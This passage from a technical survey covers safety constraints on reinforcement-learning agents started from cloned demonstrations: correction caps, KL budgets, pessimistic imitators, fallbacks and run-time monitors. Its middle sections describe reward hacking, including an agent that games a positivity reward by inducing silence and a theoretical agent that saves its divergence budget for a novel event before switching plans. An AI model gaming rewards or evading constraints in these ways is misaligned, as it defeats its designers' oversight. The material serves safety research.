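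*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) blends a learned policy with a hand-written controller, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, both in training and in use. The learned policy therefore has less authority when it is uncertain, and the controller dominates in unfamiliar states. The gate of Dodeja and colleagues instead gives the learning agent more authority far from the data, which makes sense for learning in a simulator. Rana and colleagues' approach is safer on a real robot, provided that the hand-written controller is cautious in unfamiliar states, as they assume.

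*CANDO* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed caps on the agent's edits with a penalty on large edits and a learned gate. Its clones turn random noise into actions, and the agent can edit both the noise and the resulting action. Gao and colleagues argue that a cap can exclude useful changes, because a large edit to the noise may produce a good action and a small one a bad action. The gate lets a noise edit through when a critic rates the result sufficiently higher. Final success across five simulated tasks was 91.4%, 4.1 percentage points above the best method that edits only the noise or only the action.

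This is a weak restriction on the agent's authority. A penalty sets no maximum, and the gate depends on the agent's own estimates of value. Closing the gate doesn't restore the clone's action either, because the separate correction still applies.

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) allows corrections to the base policy only for known kinds of disturbance. The base policy is a planning controller trained by reinforcement learning, not a clone. A frozen network summarises recent camera images, and the system compares the summary with typical examples of normal operation and of each known disturbance. If normal operation is the closest match, the controller acts alone. Otherwise, a small network trained for the matching disturbance adds a correction. Each of these small networks learns from pairs of better and worse actions to move the controller's action towards the better one.

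Zhao tested this on a simulated walking robot whose torso became three or five times heavier. The corrections improved performance at both weights, in two separate sets of 30 runs each, and preserved performance at the normal weight. Retraining the controller, or applying one correction everywhere, either failed to help or made normal walking worse. Recognition worked for telling normal from disturbed operation but was less reliable for telling similar disturbances apart, so Zhao assigned some of the corrections by hand. A new kind of disturbance might also resemble a known one closely enough to trigger the wrong correction.

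### Small corrections that add up

A cap on each action doesn't cap the result of many actions. The following model is a simplification of my own, not a published result. Let x be the gripper's distance from the path that the clone alone would follow. If the clone's next target preserves a fraction k of that distance, and the agent adds a correction δ no larger than α, then

x_next = k · x + δ

How far the agent can move the gripper from the path depends on α, the cap on its correction at each step, and k, the fraction of the gripper's current deviation that the clone carries into its next target. If k is below 1, the distance can approach α / (1 − k). If the clone gives absolute targets that ignore where the gripper is now, k is 0 and a 5 mm cap keeps the gripper within 5 mm of the path. If the clone partly follows the gripper's current position and k is 0.9, the same cap allows almost 50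 mm. If the clone gives relative commands such as "move 10 mm forward", k is 1 and the agent can add 5 mm at every step, which can put the gripper half a metre from the path after 100 steps.

The clone may steer back, which lowers k, but k can exceed 1 if the clone's errors grow as it moves away from the data. The same numerical limit can therefore be tight for one robot and loose for another, depending on what an action means. To limit the total, a designer can check that the robot stays within a permitted corridor, or cap the divergence summed over the episode.

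ResiP gives some evidence that local corrections can do more than make movements more precise. The demonstrators always grasped the foot of the round table from above its centre, but ResiP learned to grasp the foot from the side when the centre was out of reach. ResiP has no hard cap on its corrections, so this doesn't show that a strictly capped agent would do the same. ResFiT's developers say that their method can't discover strategies fundamentally different from the clone's. I expect that an agent can learn a new grasp if it is a few small corrections away from the clone's, but that a wholly new plan for the task is much harder to learn.

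A cap on the size of each correction limits the damage per step only where similar actions have similar consequences. At the edge of a ditch, a correction of a few millimetres can make a robot fall in and need a crane to get out.

### When the demonstrator had more authority

A clone can also be poorly suited to its limits from the start, because the people it copies worked without them. The argument below is reasoning from the definitions, not an experimental finding.

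Suppose a parked cart blocks the delivery robot's lane. The demonstrators swing left onto the verge, drive past, and turn right to get back, losing three steps on the grass. Waiting for the cart to leave would lose ten. The designer, worried about the ditch, has used a mask to forbid the agent to turn right. The clone swings left as it was taught, but then can't turn back onto the lane, so it loses all 60 remaining steps.

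For the demonstrators, starting the manoeuvre was better than waiting by 7, but for the agent it is worse by 50. A limit that checks one action at a time will still not block the swing to the left, because that action is permitted.

Reinforcement learning can correct this if the mask is on during training, because the agent then experiences being stranded. But the agent also has to try waiting, and if the clone waits only once in a thousand encounters with the cart, the agent will need about a thousand encounters, on average, before it first waits. If the mask is off during training, the manoeuvre works and the agent learns to rely on it.

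The other limits can leave the agent stuck in similar ways. If the clone steers 30 degrees to the left and the cap on corrections is 10 degrees, the agent can't keep the robot in the lane even after it has learned that it should. An agent with an intervention budget may use its last intervention to start a manoeuvre and have none left to finish it.

Deleting only the forbidden right turns from the demonstrations leaves in the swings that precede them. The designer could instead remove the whole manoeuvre, record new demonstrations with the agent's limits switched on, or have the limit block the swing unless the robot has a permitted way back. Before trying any of these, it helps to run the clone with its limits on and check what it was in the middle of doing each time they blocked an action.

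## Keeping the agent close to its demonstrators

Unlike a cap on each action, a KL budget limits how far the agent can drift from the clone over a whole episode. Some designers hope it will also stop the agent from doing anything its demonstrators would never do. The argument goes like this:

1. The demonstrators never do the harmful thing.
2. The clone behaves much like the demonstrators.
3. The KL budget keeps the agent close to the clone.
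4. So the agent stays close to the demonstrators, and doesn't do the harmful thing either.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, grant that the demonstrators reliably avoid a given outcome, but show that this doesn't guarantee that an agent kept close to them will avoid it too. They had in mind language models that developers were improving by reinforcement learning while keeping them close to a model that only predicts text. Imitation research still studies this approach. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses learners kept close to a reference policy that may come from behaviour cloning.

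### What a budget allows

KL regularisation, the general name for this kind of training, comes in two main forms. A KL penalty changes the reward at each step to

r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of one nat, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If β is 0.1, a departure of 10 nats costs 1 unit of reward, and the agent will make it whenever it gains more than that. A KL budget of 10 nats rules out anything that takes the total above 10, however large the gain.

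Some algorithms instead limit how far each training update can move the policy. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post on the history of these methods, gives Trust Region Policy Optimization as an example. This limit makes training more stable, but thousands of small updates can still move the policy far from the clone.

A divergence budget for a whole episode is workable because of a chain rule, which *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses. The divergence between two policies' distributions over whole episodes equals the expected sum of their divergences at each step, in the states the agent visits. A program can therefore keep a running total of the per-step divergences during an episode.

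To see what a budget of b nats allows, take any outcome that has probability q under the clone and p under the agent. It follows from the definition of KL divergence that

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ b

If q is zero, p must be zero, which is the main attraction of KL regularisation. But if q is small, p can still be large. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent raise the probability of an outcome from 1 in 22,026 to 1. The same budget lets it raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to about 52%, and even 1 nat is enough to raise it to about 6%.

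### Close to the clone, far from the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues show the gap in the argument with a coin. Suppose the demonstrator's coin never lands heads, the clone's lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and the agent copies the clone exactly. Then

- KL(agent ‖ clone) = 0
- KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) = −log 0.999 ≈ 0.001
- KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) = ∞

The agent matches the clone exactly, and the clone is very close to the demonstrator in the sense that cloning aims for. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is still infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. Cloning hardly penalises a clone for giving such actions a small probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence between agent and clone and the divergence between clone and demonstrator can both be arbitrarily small while the agent's divergence from the demonstrator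 remains infinite.

An infinite divergence from the demonstrators may do little harm if the bad outcome stays at one in a thousand. It becomes a problem when reinforcement learning rewards that outcome. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot measures progress by counting wheel turns, and the wheels spin freely in the ditch. The demonstrators never swerve right, but the clone does so with probability 0.001 at each step. An agent that always swerves right on the first step adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to its divergence from the clone. If it then acts as the clone would in the ditch, it adds nothing more.

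An agent can swerve right while staying even closer to the clone. The clone swerves right at least once in 9.5% of its 100-step runs, so a policy that reproduces only those runs diverges from the clone by log(1/0.095), about 2.4 nats. The earlier policy, which swerves left one time in ten, diverges by about 37 nats over the same 100 steps. A limit of 10 nats would therefore forbid habitual swerving onto the grass but permit a single swerve to the right, which requires a crane for recovery.

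### Situations without precedent

More demonstrations would make the clone's stray swerves rarer on the ordinary lane. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns situations that no demonstration covers, and it assumes an ideal clone that uses Solomonoff induction. This clone takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations. Shorter programs start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards programs that predict the demonstrators well.

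Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the function the agent maximises, and E an event that has just happened for the first time, such as snow on the lane. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy that does better than v and whose divergence from the clone, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) bits

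Here ξ is the probability that the ideal predictor gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a constant for some fixed code, such as the search for a good plan. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The published statement divides the sum by log 2, which in nats is a looser bound than the proof supports.)

The proof uses programs that make the same predictions on every demonstration. For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is another that adds an instruction to switch to maximising U once it snows. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until it snows, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. When it snows, the clone still gives the reward-maximising plan a probability of at least 2^−Δ, so adopting that plan adds at most Δ bits to the agent's KL divergence from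 the clone.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 693 nats. The agent incurs this only once, so over the next million actions it averages at most about 0.0007 nats per action, and a designer who watches only the average would barely notice it.

The amount of training data affects the bound mainly through K(E). As demonstrations accumulate, most of the simplest events have already happened, so a new one tends to take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one million is a new event with a short description. An agent could behave like the clone until such an event, saving its budget, and then switch to different behaviour.

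The theorem doesn't prove that the near-optimal policy is harmful. If U captured everything the designer wanted, an easy route to a high U would be desirable. Cohen and colleagues assume that U leaves something out, and cite earlier arguments that an extremely successful reward maximiser would try to take control of its own reward. The assumption is true of the robot that counts wheel turns, because the example is set up that way.

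The problem is not limited to KL divergence. Total variation distance, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Even if the clone were perfect, a cap of 0.1 on this distance would let the agent move 10% of its probability to an action no demonstrator would take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap only reward-maximising actions gain probability, and these are the actions the designer is worried about.

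### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for something similar in practice using a version of Mixtral, an openly available language model, that only predicts text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

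They first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a size that worked. A small penalty didn't restrain the agent once it had found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning anything. So they built the budget into the policy. At each token, the network outputs a distribution and the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes that distribution with Mixtral's so that the result diverges from Mixtral's by the chosen amount. It then reduces the remaining budget by the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the selected token.

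Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the rest. Discarding it is reasonable if the aim is to study agents that optimise well, but it leaves three runs for each budget.

The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty replies take so little space that many more fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent established mutual silence early on, then switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more replies. Ten nats weren't enough to change the spacing or guarantee that the student would stay silent, but the agent used almost all of them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

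Once an agent has fallen silent, staying silent adds little divergence from the clone, because the clone gives a high probability to patterns continuing. Suppose Mixtral gives the start of a lasting silence a probability of 1 in 22,026. Starting it adds 10 nats. If Mixtral then continues the silence with a probability of 99.9% at each token, the next 250 tokens add only 0.25 nats in total. These figures are illustrative, but in the measurements, too, a large fraction of the total divergence came from the first few empty replies. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the divergence budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token had fallen.

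They also asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it chose each side.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent v. clone | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. clone | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student, though they didn't measure this in the training text. If they are right, the agent is probably further from real teachers than from the clone of them.

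They acknowledge the gap between the theorem and the experiment. Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no computer can carry out, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. The theory also relies on near-optimal policies being simple. The experiment didn't test this premise, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The experiment does show that, within a fairly tight budget, reinforcement learning can find a simple pattern that the clone rarely starts but readily continues, though no agent waited for a new event and then changed its plans.

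A commenter on the forum post about KL divergence similarly notes that the penalty keeps each sentence natural, but a series of natural sentences can still lead to reward hacking.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the budget but replacing the clone with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

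Suppose three models of the delivery robot's demonstrator are equally plausible, and it snows for the first time:

| | Straight on | Left | Right | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 0% | 5% | – |
| Model B | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | – |
| Model C | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | – |
| Average | 70% | 5% | 3.3% | 21.7% | – |
| Lowest | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 45% |

An ordinary Bayesian clone averages the three models' probabilities, and an agent kept close to it can swerve right with certainty by using 3.4 nats of its budget. The pessimistic imitator gives "right" a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows that swerve. It also rules out "left", which two of the three models allow. If the agent acts here without asking, it uses at least 0.6 nats (−log 0.55), even if it chooses among the remaining actions in the same proportions as the imitator, and 17 such steps would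 exceed a budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, ask for help.

The parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models, so it is more cautious and asks more questions.

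If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator)

so a budget measured from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator. This closes the gap that the coin exposed. If w is the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes that 99%.

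Even then, the guarantee strictly rules out only what the demonstrators would never do. A budget of 10 nats measured from the demonstrators themselves still lets the agent always make a mistake that they make once in 22,026 opportunities. The flight-simulator pilots' logs were full of inattentive actions, so an agent kept within this budget of those pilots would have many such mistakes available to it.

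The number of questions has a bound too. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and A is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The bound covers the sum over all time, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate, but it can still ask infinitely many questions. If θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be only about 2.6, while the expected number of questions would reach about 2,000 in the first million steps and keep growing.

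*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* also reports a small simulation. A travel agent picks four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million models of how she chooses. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked her 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theoretical bound for this case is around 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound therefore guarantees that asking eventually fades out, but it is too loose to show how soon.

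The guarantees require that the true demonstrator be among the models and that α be chosen well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the first condition infeasible in many settings, and they have no general method for choosing α. When Cohen and colleagues proposed the imitator as a base policy, nobody had a tractable way to compute it for a large model, so they couldn't test it with reinforcement learning. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but they wouldn't rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

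Keeping the agent close to its demonstrators may also limit what it can do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the plan works only until somebody wants something done that people can't do themselves. Another argues that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to imagine the steps. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, saying they expect their approach to perform somewhat above human level but not as well as possible.

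### Other ways to be pessimistic

The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator may be consensus sampling, from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. The connection is an inference from the two algorithms. Consensus sampling takes k existing models, of which the user assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

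(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

where each model supplies its own probability for that output. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. When s is 1, the rule uses the lowest probability any model gives, as the pessimistic imitator does.

In a test with 30 prompts and three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It declined to answer 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and none when R was 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The unsafe source was also easy to detect because it put all its probability on its own picture.

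The main obstacle is that two harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the method would then almost always decline. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap between models when there are few possible answers, which suggests that the method would suit a robot with four actions better than a program that writes essays. But their guarantee covers one request at a time, so risk can build up over an episode. The method also doesn't learn from the cases it declines. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that its protection weakens sharply when an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying and excluding those models.

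Another approach is to train the reward model to give cautious estimates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty greatly improved language models trained on an ordinary learned reward. With a cautious reward model, the language models did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy. Cautious reward estimates can therefore sometimes protect against a flawed reward better than keeping the agent close to a clone.

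*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to an agent that can hand control to a trusted mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, and it hands over control whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. For example, if L is 100 and the agent thinks its best plan has a 2% chance of earning −100 forever and will otherwise earn 1, the expected value is −1.02 and the mentor takes over. After the agent has had long experience of good rewards, only unfamiliar situations should look that risky to it. The agent is a mathematical model that, like Solomonoff induction, no computer can run exactly.

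### When the clone is too sure of itself

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the clone is too open-minded about new situations. Real clones can have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones for simulated robots that output a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. If the agent's distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence for a single action number is

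KL(agent ‖ clone) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means are 0.2 apart. The divergence is 2 nats if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 247 nats if σ₀ is 0.01. The pull on the agent's action is proportional to 1/σ₀², so it becomes a hundred times stronger and outweighs anything the critic has learned.

Cloning doesn't train the network to have high predictive variance away from the demonstrations, and Rudner and colleagues found that the variance often shrank almost to zero there. The KL penalty then makes the agent match the clone most closely in states where the clone had no demonstrations to learn from.

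To isolate the effect of variance, they took clones with the same average actions, good enough to reach 60% of the best performance, and changed only the variance. As the variance shrank, the penalties and gradients grew, and learning slowed or failed. Setting a minimum variance keeps them from exploding, but the clone is still at least as confident far from the data as close to it.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to recorded examples and becomes less certain farther from them. In a test of opening a door with a simulated hand, they gave every clone the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and compared different estimates of the variance. With the Gaussian process, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks, success never rose above 20% and later declined.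 With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took about 47 seconds with the Gaussian process, compared with 12 without it.

The result for groups of networks may also apply to the pessimistic imitator. If its set of models were a group like these, they might all assign high probability to the same wrong action in an unfamiliar state, and the imitator wouldn't ask for help. This is an inference, since Rudner and colleagues didn't study asking for help.

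The two remedies also have opposing effects. The penalty for moving the average action by 1 is 50 nats when σ₀ is 0.1, but about 2.3 nats when σ₀ is 1. A clone that becomes less certain away from its data therefore gives the agent the most freedom where no demonstrator has shown what is safe. That suits a simulator, as do gates that allow corrections only far from the data. For a robot beside a real ditch, the pessimistic imitator's approach is better, provided somebody can respond before the robot has to move.

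## Falling back to a default action

The pessimistic imitator is useful only if somebody can answer before the robot has to move. If nobody can, the system needs a fallback that works without a person. The simplest is a default action, a single fixed command such as cutting the delivery robot's motor. Another is a backup policy, a trusted controller that can keep choosing actions for many steps, such as a program that slows the robot down, steers it back to the middle of the lane and parks it.

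### What makes a fallback safe

A fallback is safe in a given state if it leads to an acceptable state in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines this precisely using two sets of states. The safe set contains the states the designer permits. The invariant set is a subset of the safe set that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. A state is recoverable if the system can take the agent's next action and then reach the invariant set within N steps of following the backup policy, without leaving the safe set along the way.

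Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards the ditch at 1 metre per second. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.5 m to stop, and the system makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. At 0.75 m from the edge, one more step at the same speed leaves 0.55 m, which is enough room to stop, so the agent may continue. At 0.55 m, another step would leave only 0.35 m, so the fallback has to brake now, and the robot stops 0.05 m from the edge. A rule that checked only whether the next position was on dry land would let the robot continue until it was 0.15 m from the edge, too close to stop in time.

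*RECREG* (2026), a later paper by the same authors, gives two similar examples: a car that is already closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, and a submarine that no longer has time to surface before its oxygen runs out. Neither has failed yet, but no fallback can prevent failure.

### Doing nothing in three places

Designers often choose "do nothing" as the default, but the phrase is ambiguous. When software stops sending commands, some machines switch off and others carry on at their last setting. How safe either is depends on the machine and its surroundings. The robot and infusion examples below are invented, while the motorway example has documented parallels.

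Doing nothing is a good default for a robot parked on level ground with its brakes on. If it receives no command, it stays where it is, which is acceptable unless it is blocking a fire exit, and it has no deadline to meet.

If the default action is to hold steering and speed, a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway is safe only until the road bends or the traffic slows. If the default is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after 5 seconds and 75 metres, in the path of fast traffic. Regulations require an automated car that can't continue driving to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is the least risky state available, which isn't necessarily a safe one. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) lists an unintended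 halt on a motorway acceleration lane as a hazard, because vehicles joining the motorway would hit the stationary one.

A backup policy that can find the hard shoulder and drive there is therefore much better than one that simply stops. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

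*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such stops going wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of one neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These are selected incidents with no count of the crashes that stopping prevented, so they can't show that stopping is a bad default overall. But the San Francisco case shows that a default that is tolerable for one vehicle may not be for a whole fleet at once.

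When an agent adjusts the rate of a patient's continuous intravenous infusion, neither keeping the last rate nor stopping the pump is acceptable indefinitely. Keeping the last rate is dangerous if the agent has just set it wrongly or the patient's condition changes, and stopping the pump is dangerous if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure. The system therefore needs a backup policy, perhaps one that returns to a prescribed rate and sounds an alarm. This only gives someone time to respond, and how much time depends on the drug and the patient.

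### A monitor outside the agent

The best-known design for triggering a fallback from outside is the Simplex architecture, which according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) was then about 20 years old. In this design, a monitor switches between a high-performance but unverified controller and a simple, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. Simplex belongs to a broader family of methods called run-time assurance.

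The hard part is deciding when to switch controllers. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule that works like the braking example. The monitor calculates what would happen if the unverified controller acted for one more interval and the safe controller then took over for good. If this would keep the system safe, the unverified controller may act. If not, the safe controller takes over immediately, which the previous check showed to be safe. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one.

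The guarantee is the same whether the agent is a poor clone or reinforcement learning has moved it far from a good one. An outside monitor is therefore a natural safeguard against the drift that a warm start can't prevent. The guarantee does depend on the monitor's model of the machine, and on both the monitor and the safe controller running. An operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection.

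Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify in advance. One approach, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), is to verify the safe controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another makes no assumptions about the backup and checks its plans as the system runs, so the system can always revert to the last trajectory that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that run-time checks can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, the checks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

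An early commercial example is the cooling controller that Google and DeepMind put in charge of several data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which staff could carry out or ignore. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), it saved around 40% of the cooling systems' energy. The new one acted by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it worked:

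1. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use.
2. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and chose the most efficient of those that met the safety constraints.
3. The local control system in the data centre checked the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out.
4. If the AI system violated a constraint anyway, control switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state.
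5. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules would take over.

The ordinary rules are a full backup policy because they can run the plant indefinitely. The switch to a neutral state happens after a constraint violation, whereas Simplex switches before one. Switching afterwards is safe only if the constraints leave a margin before any real damage, which seems plausible for a building that warms up slowly but not for a vehicle beside a ditch.

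Google and DeepMind also narrowed the range in which the controller could operate, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These are the companies' own early figures, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system fell back.

### When the agent has to choose the fallback

The alternative to an outside monitor is to make the fallback one of the agent's own actions. The agent may detect problems that a simple rule would miss, but behaviour cloning makes it unlikely to fall back in response. The argument below rests on reasoning from the definitions, not on a published result.

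People who record demonstrations are there to do the task. They seldom hand control to anyone, because they are the ones a machine would hand it to. Suppose the delivery robot has a fifth action, "park and wait", that its demonstrators never used. Cloning doesn't leave that action's probability alone. In a network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, each recorded step lowers the score of every action the demonstrator didn't take, by an amount proportional to

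π(a | s)

This push weakens as the probability shrinks, but it never changes direction. Say it leaves parking with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Reinforcement learning could make the agent park more often again, but only after the agent has tried parking when it helps. If snow makes parking the best choice at one point in one run out of a hundred, the agent needs a million runs, on average, before it first parks at such a point.

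A KL budget makes the problem worse because the safe action uses more of it than the disastrous one. Always parking at that point adds log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the agent's divergence from the clone, which nearly uses up a budget of 10. Always swerving into the ditch adds only 6.9 nats, because the clone is more likely to make that steering error than to park.

A clone trained on logs that consist mostly of inaction can learn never to act. If an operator watching a machine intervenes in 1% of recorded steps, a clone that never intervenes agrees with the operator 99% of the time, and a designer who looks only at accuracy may think it excellent. Even a clone that gives intervention a 1% probability in every state has an average loss only about 0.056 nats per step higher than a perfect clone's. If the system executes the most probable action, that clone never intervenes. Doing nothing is also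 the usual choice in much of power-grid control, where it can be the right action or can lead to a failure.

There are several possible remedies, none of them tested for this purpose in the work discussed here:

- **Record fallbacks deliberately.** Designers can give demonstrators a "park" button and include situations that call for it. They can also borrow from DAgger and ask people to mark the points in the clone's own runs where it should have parked.
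- **Set a minimum probability.** A floor of 1% would get the agent to try parking, but over 100 steps it would also park unnecessarily in 63% of runs. The counting formula of Wagenmaker and colleagues is more selective. With five actions, it gives parking 20% in a state with no demonstrations and about 0.5% after 200 recorded visits. They mix in only a small share of this distribution, so the actual figures would be lower.
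- **Leave the fallback out of the KL budget.** The budget can apply only to how the agent acts when it doesn't park. Parking then needs a limit or a cost of its own, or an agent that finds the task difficult may simply stop doing it.
- **Separate "whether" from "what".** For logs of inaction, one model can predict whether the operator would intervene and another which action they would take. Counting each intervention 99 times also gets the clone to act, but it turns a 1% chance of intervention into 50%, so designers have to correct the probabilities afterwards.

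The simplest solution is to keep an outside trigger as well. Missing demonstrations can't weaken a rule that never learned from them.

### Comparing the agent's risk with the backup's

An outside trigger still needs to know when to act. The obvious rule is to take over when the proposed action is too risky. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, argue that the trigger should instead ask whether the backup would do better. Their method, SAILR, estimates the risk of a proposed action, Q̄(s, a), as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the backup policy μ acts from then on. (Later failures count for slightly less because of the discount factor.) It then subtracts the risk of letting the backup act straight away, and intervenes when

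Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold. The two cases below use a threshold of 0.05 and compare SAILR with a rule that blocks any risk above 0.25.

| Risk of proposed action | Risk of backup | Difference | SAILR | Fixed limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | Agent acts | Backup acts |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | Backup acts | Agent acts |

In the first case, the risk is high whoever is in control, and switching to the backup would reduce it by only two percentage points. SAILR lets the agent continue, though a 30% risk may still be unacceptable. In the second case, the fixed limit allows a risk that the backup could almost eliminate.

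The guarantee is also relative to the backup. With γ for the discount factor, and σ for how far the risk estimates can be too low from one step to the next, Wagener and colleagues prove that

risk with SAILR ≤ estimated risk of the backup from the start + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

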